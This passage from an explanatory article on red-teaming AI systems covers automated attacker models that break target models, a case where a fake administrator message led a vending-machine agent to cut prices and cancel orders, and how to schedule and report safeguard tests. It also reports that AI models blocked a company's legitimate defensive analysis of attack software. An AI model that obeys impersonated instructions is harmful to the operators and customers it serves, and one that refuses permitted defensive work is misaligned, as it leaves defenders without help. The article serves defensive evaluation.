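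On scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases and human attackers did so in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-Red* (2026). This lead comes partly from being able to practise on the target. The ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try drafts on GPT-5.1 first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

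OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 84%, which is a share of scenarios rather than attempts. OpenAI reports a lower success rate, 0.05%, for attacks that a user types to override the developer's instructions.

GPT-5.6 was much less resistant to unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of the training. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, so the 0.05% figure is a poor guide to what a new attacker could do. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images, and these results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist them.

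OpenAI says the training left the model's normal abilities unaffected, and that it checked for excessive refusals. If so, honest users lose very little. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, with an attacker it keeps private so criminals can't use it.

A small developer can't afford training on this scale, but it can use open models to attack its product before release and train its own model or filters on the attacks that succeed.

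### Limiting what the system can do

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes follow a planted instruction, so the developer should also ask what happens when it does. In one trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did this by sending a message with fake information that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator.

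The developer could train the agent to be less likely to act on such messages. It could also have ordinary software check the administrator's login before any price changes. The software doesn't read the message, so the wording can't affect the check. The machine already had a minimum price of $0.50, and a higher minimum for expensive items would have made the attack much less profitable.

Kurakin and colleagues mention two research designs, CaMeL and FIDES, that apply this idea to agents in general, using principles from ordinary computer security. They conclude that making models more resistant probably isn't enough without other defences.

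Limits on single actions can still allow a harmful sequence. Kurakin and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which an agent lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. An administrator might ask for any one of these steps, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. A better limit would require approval before the agent deletes many files, whatever it did beforehand.

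Approvals slow people down, and someone who gets thirty requests a day may start approving them without looking. Approvals are best kept for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Limits on actions help much less against chatbot jailbreaks, where the harm comes from the answer itself.

### Whether open models help defenders too

Stricter safeguards may push defenders towards open models. CBS News reported that Hugging Face turned to open models after the July break-in because Claude Opus and Claude Fable blocked its attempts to take apart the attackers' software.

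In the July letter, more than 70 companies accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but don't think governments should respond by banning them. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and that defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

According to CBS News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open models seem at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Peng and colleagues used an open model to improve a filter, but an attacker could use the same model to write variations that get past a filter.

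Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, its model known for finding software flaws, in April 2026. He later judged that GLM-5.3 had reached that level of ability, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected such a release to cause more security incidents, but saw this as the acceleration of an existing problem.

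A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures called "Black October" followed. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He thought he should have explained what he meant by "fine" and given more credit to people in AI safety who had reasonably predicted a new era of instability. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, though he thinks people are good at muddling through. He describes his view as closer to the idea that open models provide balance between attack and defence.

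Lambert also discusses an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He uses the experiment to show that an attacker who has found a flaw must still get people to visit the site. That extra step offers little reassurance, because criminals already know how to get people to click on links.

The October disclosures don't show whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Each one means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is partly a success for defenders. Researchers would need to compare how many flaws attackers exploited with how many defenders fixed in time. Attackers can use open models whichever side gains more, so a developer should test its safeguards with them without waiting for that comparison. It should also have a way to help defenders whom those safeguards would otherwise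 turn away.

### Why a passed test expires

GPT-5.1 seemed fairly robust when people attacked it but very weak when GPT-Red did, though the model itself had not changed. Similarly, an unchanged product that resists every free attack writer today may fail when a better one comes out.

A stronger open model can affect three parts of the evaluation. It may write better attacks, and it may be a better stand-in for the product's model or filters. It may also match the ability that the safeguard protects, and then the developer might decide to loosen the safeguard instead of repairing it.

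Developers can prepare for this because the best closed models are usually ahead. If open models trail by about four months, the best closed attack writer today is roughly as good as the free one will be four months after the closed one came out:

expected date = release date of the closed attack writer + lag

This is an inference, because the four-month lag is for general ability (the lag is up to seven months on cyber tasks) and the lag for writing attacks may be different. It could be much shorter if someone trains an open model specifically to write attacks, as Yin and colleagues did with a small model.

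### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer claims that attackers with open models can break no more than 5% of its test scenarios. On 1 December, it tests the product using attacks written by the best open models for the task, which break 3% of the scenarios, and by a closed model released on 1 October. A new test and any repairs would take five weeks.

| | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
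| Open attack writers match the closed one | 1 February | 1 May |
| Latest date to start the new test | 28 December | 27 March |

The developer should use the dates for the shorter lag, because leaving the product exposed is worse than spending some money on an early test. It should count the four months from the release of the closed attack writer, which was already two months old when the developer ran its own test, so only two months remain after that test.

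If the closed attack writer breaks 4% of the scenarios, the product will probably still meet the claim on 1 February, and the developer can wait until late December. If it breaks 13%, the developer should begin repairs at once. If free attack writers improved steadily from 3% to 13% between 1 December and 1 February, they would pass the 5% limit around 13 December. But they improve in jumps when someone releases a new model, so the date could easily be earlier or later.

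GPT-Red doesn't fit this schedule well. An open model that catches up with GPT-5.5 in general ability won't have had GPT-Red's special training, so open models will probably take longer to match GPT-Red at writing attacks. Specially trained attackers are useful for finding weaknesses early, but a closed model without that training is better for setting the date of the next test. A developer that can't get a closed model with its safeguards removed should test again after every major open release.

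### What should trigger a new test

The schedule only sets the latest date. The developer should test sooner if any of these things happens:

- A new open model beats the old ones at attacking a practice target, or closely resembles the product's model or filters.
- Someone publishes a new attack method, or a finished program for one that used to take months of work.
- The developer changes the model, its instructions or the filter settings, gives an agent a new tool, or offers the product in a new way.
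- The developer repairs a weakness, since the repair may have reopened an old one or blocked harmless requests.
- Monitoring or an outside report reveals a successful attack that the test missed.
- The model's weights leak, or another secret that the claim depends on.

Running the full test every time would be expensive, so for most of these events the developer can start with a short check that uses its saved attacks, the new open model or method, and a sample of harmless requests. If anything gets through that didn't before, the developer should run the full test.

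### What a test report must state

Readers can judge a result only if they know what the attackers had and what the developer switched off. The example below gives the minimum they need to know, with invented details for a travel-booking agent.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers with open models break no more than 5% of 200 prompt-injection scenarios within 150 tries each |
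| Product | Version 4.2 with its normal filter settings, tested 1–14 December |
| Attack writers | Three named open models without refusals and one closed model, none with special training |
| Knowledge | The published design of the filters, but not the agent's reasoning |
| Offline work | 500 GPU-hours on two named stand-ins |
| Live work | Up to 30,000 tries for each attack writer, with at most 9,000 flags |
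| Protections switched off | Account bans |
| Definition of success | The agent makes the attacker's booking, as checked by a program |
| Results | Each attack writer's success rate after 10, 50 and 150 tries |
| Harmless requests | The agent refused 40 of 10,000 |
| Next test | Begins by 28 December, or sooner after a listed trigger |

Reporting these details lets readers work out things that the developer didn't measure. For example, if an attacker drew 9,000 flags in a test with bans off, and the company normally bans an account after 20 flags, the attacker would normally have lost 450 accounts. The product may therefore be safer than the success rate suggests.

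For a jailbreak test, the report should also include the judge's error rates and how much of the harmful task open models can already do without the product. If the developer offers a less restricted version to verified users, the report should include separate results for that version.

The report doesn't have to include working attacks, but keeping them secret makes results hard to check. Kurakin and colleagues say that outsiders can repeat almost none of the existing adaptive attacks on a new model, because most researchers withhold their code or attack models for fear of misuse. A developer with a private attacker could let an outside evaluator run it under a confidentiality agreement. The report should then name the evaluator and state whether the evaluator chose the scenarios and whether the developer could stop them from publishing a bad result.
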